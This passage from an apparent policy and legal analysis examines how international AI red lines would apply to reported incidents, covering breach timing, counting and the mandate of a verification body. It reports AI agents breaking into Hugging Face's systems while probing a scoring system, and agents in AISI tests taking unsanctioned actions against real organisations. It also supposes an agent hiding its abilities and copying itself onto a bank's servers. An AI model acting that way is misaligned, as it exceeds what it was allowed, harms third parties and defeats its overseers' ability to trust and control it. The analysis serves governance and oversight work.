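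Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call has an item that clearly covers the break-in, even though it seems an easy case of forbidden behavior. The Beijing statement's cyberattack item is about ability rather than behavior. Its power-seeking item covers actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence, and access to another company's systems arguably does that. But if the item is about purpose, agents that were trying to understand a scoring system may not have been seeking power. The Global Call's cyber example restricts the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and it's debatable whether Hugging Face is critical infrastructure. The World Economic Forum article covers the incident most directly, with a line against breaking into computer systems. Clause 2 of the three-clause draft for power grids would also cover it directly if it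 extended to other networks.

Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, so a use prohibition wouldn't apply, but the people running the test may still have been at fault. "Release" can include accidents, as when a factory releases gas because a valve fails. An adjudicator could therefore treat a failure of containment as an uncontrolled release. That would stretch the campaign's wording somewhat, but less than claiming that OpenAI "used" its agents for the attack.

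A similar incident at AISI shows why blaming only the system or only the testers is too simple. On July 28, the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, traced them to a cybersecurity challenge the institute had run 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that the models tested came from those two companies. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and had switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do.

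The testers made the actions possible but didn't ask for them, and no agent took such an action in the other 112 runs. A behavior prohibition can therefore count the actions as breaches whether or not the testers were careless. Carelessness should affect who pays for the damage and whether the tests may continue. If the adjudicator ignored the agents' conduct because the conditions were permissive, developers could dismiss almost anything that happened in a test. But if it punished every incident in full, laboratories would have a reason to test less or to leave incidents unreported. A sensible rule would reduce the penalty for a tester that contains an incident quickly and discloses it, as AISI did.

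### Four questions that the wording leaves open

The same uncertainties affect all three cases, and drafters could resolve most of them with a sentence or two.

| Question | An example of wording that would settle it |
|---|---|
| When does the breach occur? | "A developer is in breach from the day it releases a model that fails the agreed test." |
| Which safeguards count? | "Testers shall remove all safeguards", or "safeguards count if they withstand 100 hours of expert attack." |
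| What does approval excuse? | "The owner of each machine may approve, in writing, a stated number of copies." |
| Can one event breach several items? | "Each item applies separately, but a single event leads to a single penalty." |

The date of a breach matters most when a model changes owners. Suppose one company trains a model in January and sells it to another in May, and testers first discover a forbidden ability in June. If the red line forbids developing a system with that ability, the seller breached it in January. If the line forbids deploying a system with a *demonstrated* ability, the seller never breached it, and the buyer breaches it only if it keeps the model online after the June test.

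One event can easily breach several items. An agent that hid its abilities from its developer, broke into a bank and copied itself onto the bank's servers to get more computing power could breach all of the Beijing lines except the one on weapons. Some of those breaches would be actions and others would be abilities that the event revealed, so they might have begun months apart.

It's also unclear how to count breaches of a single item. About 700 agents carried out the one attack on Hugging Face, so a country that counts agents would look far worse than one that counts attacks. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in its ten runs, so its own incident could count as one breach, ten or 19. If penalties rise with each breach, the counting method could affect the penalty more than the damage does.

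### When a heading contradicts its item

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters give unclear treaty wording its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. None of the lists is a treaty, so these rules don't bind their readers. But negotiators may well copy wording from the lists into a treaty, and the rules would then apply to that wording.

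A heading is part of an item's context, so it can help an interpreter choose between two meanings that the words allow. But it's a weak reason to give the words a meaning they don't ordinarily have. Negotiators sometimes limit its influence further. Under a footnote in the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, article titles are included solely to assist the reader.

The wording and purpose of the Global Call's self-replication example favor treating it as a capability prohibition, even though its heading is "behaviors". The example uses the word "capable", which ordinarily refers to ability, and the heading hardly contradicts this if behaviors are what systems "can do", as the FAQ explains. The red lines are also meant to prevent severe and potentially irreversible harms, which is a reason to apply the rule before a system has copied itself.

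The impersonation item doesn't mention intent, so a bank whose chatbot claims to be a woman in Leeds would breach it even if the bank didn't intend the deception. The heading "uses" might suggest that intent is required, but it wouldn't change that result.

The weapons example is harder because "facilitate" can mean either actually helping someone or being able to help, and an adjudicator could reasonably choose either reading. The heading supports the first if "behaviors" has its usual meaning, but the second if the FAQ's explanation governs. The purpose of the red lines can also support either reading. A rule against weapons of mass destruction that applies only after a system has helped someone may come too late. But the FAQ also describes red lines as a way of "allowing safe innovation to continue", and a developer could argue that this protects a capable model with strong safeguards.

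If the meaning is still ambiguous, the Vienna Convention lets interpreters consult the drafting records, which could clarify the garbled sentence about children. If no record settles the question and a breach carries criminal penalties, courts generally give the accused the benefit of the doubt. An item left vague to broaden its reach could therefore apply to fewer cases than its drafters intended.

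### The mandate a technical body would need

Segerie's proposal to let a technical body set the thresholds could also resolve many of these problems. The Global Call's FAQ proposes an international body to develop standard auditing protocols and independently verify compliance, and describes the existing network of national AI safety and security institutes as well placed to help. Specialists are better qualified than diplomats to decide how realistic a replication test should be, how long safeguards should withstand attack, and what baseline to measure a model's help against.

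But the institutes' present role is too narrow for the job. AISI tests models in cooperation with their developers and does not approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye points out. An international body with the same role could report whether a model passed a test, but it couldn't decide whether a failure was a breach or make anyone act on it.

Governments would first have to choose what kind of prohibition each item is. A technical body can decide how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand, but whether developers may release a dangerous model with safeguards at all is a political choice about how much risk to accept and who should bear it. If governments leave that choice to the body, the countries that dislike its answer will say that they never agreed to it. They would then have to give the body at least these powers:

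- access to models before release, with and without safeguards
- the right to obtain logs from developers, from companies running the systems and from the victims of an incident
- authority to set and update test conditions and thresholds, with notice to developers
- the right to investigate accidents during testing, including those at government institutes

Monitoring use prohibitions would also require investigators who can question witnesses and inspect government records, because testing experts have no special ability to find out what a police force does with its cameras or what orders a general has given. Many states would resist admitting such investigators.

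The body that gathers the evidence should not also rule on breaches. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, the campaign's model for its technical body, inspectors report what they find and a board of member states decides whether a country has broken its obligations. With AI, the roles should also be separate because a test can itself cause an incident. If AISI had ruled on breaches in August 2026, it would have had to judge its own evaluation.

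Even a strong mandate wouldn't make the evidence conclusive. The FAQ points to the verification body for chemical weapons, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tonnes of declared stockpiles. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but they can't measure an AI system's abilities as directly. Uuk and colleagues note that for the most dangerous properties, realistic tests may be impossible under responsible research practices. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a system onto the internet to see whether it can survive there. The treaty would therefore also have to set a standard of proof, including how strong a laboratory result must be before a developer has to stop a release, and whether doubt counts for or against the developer.
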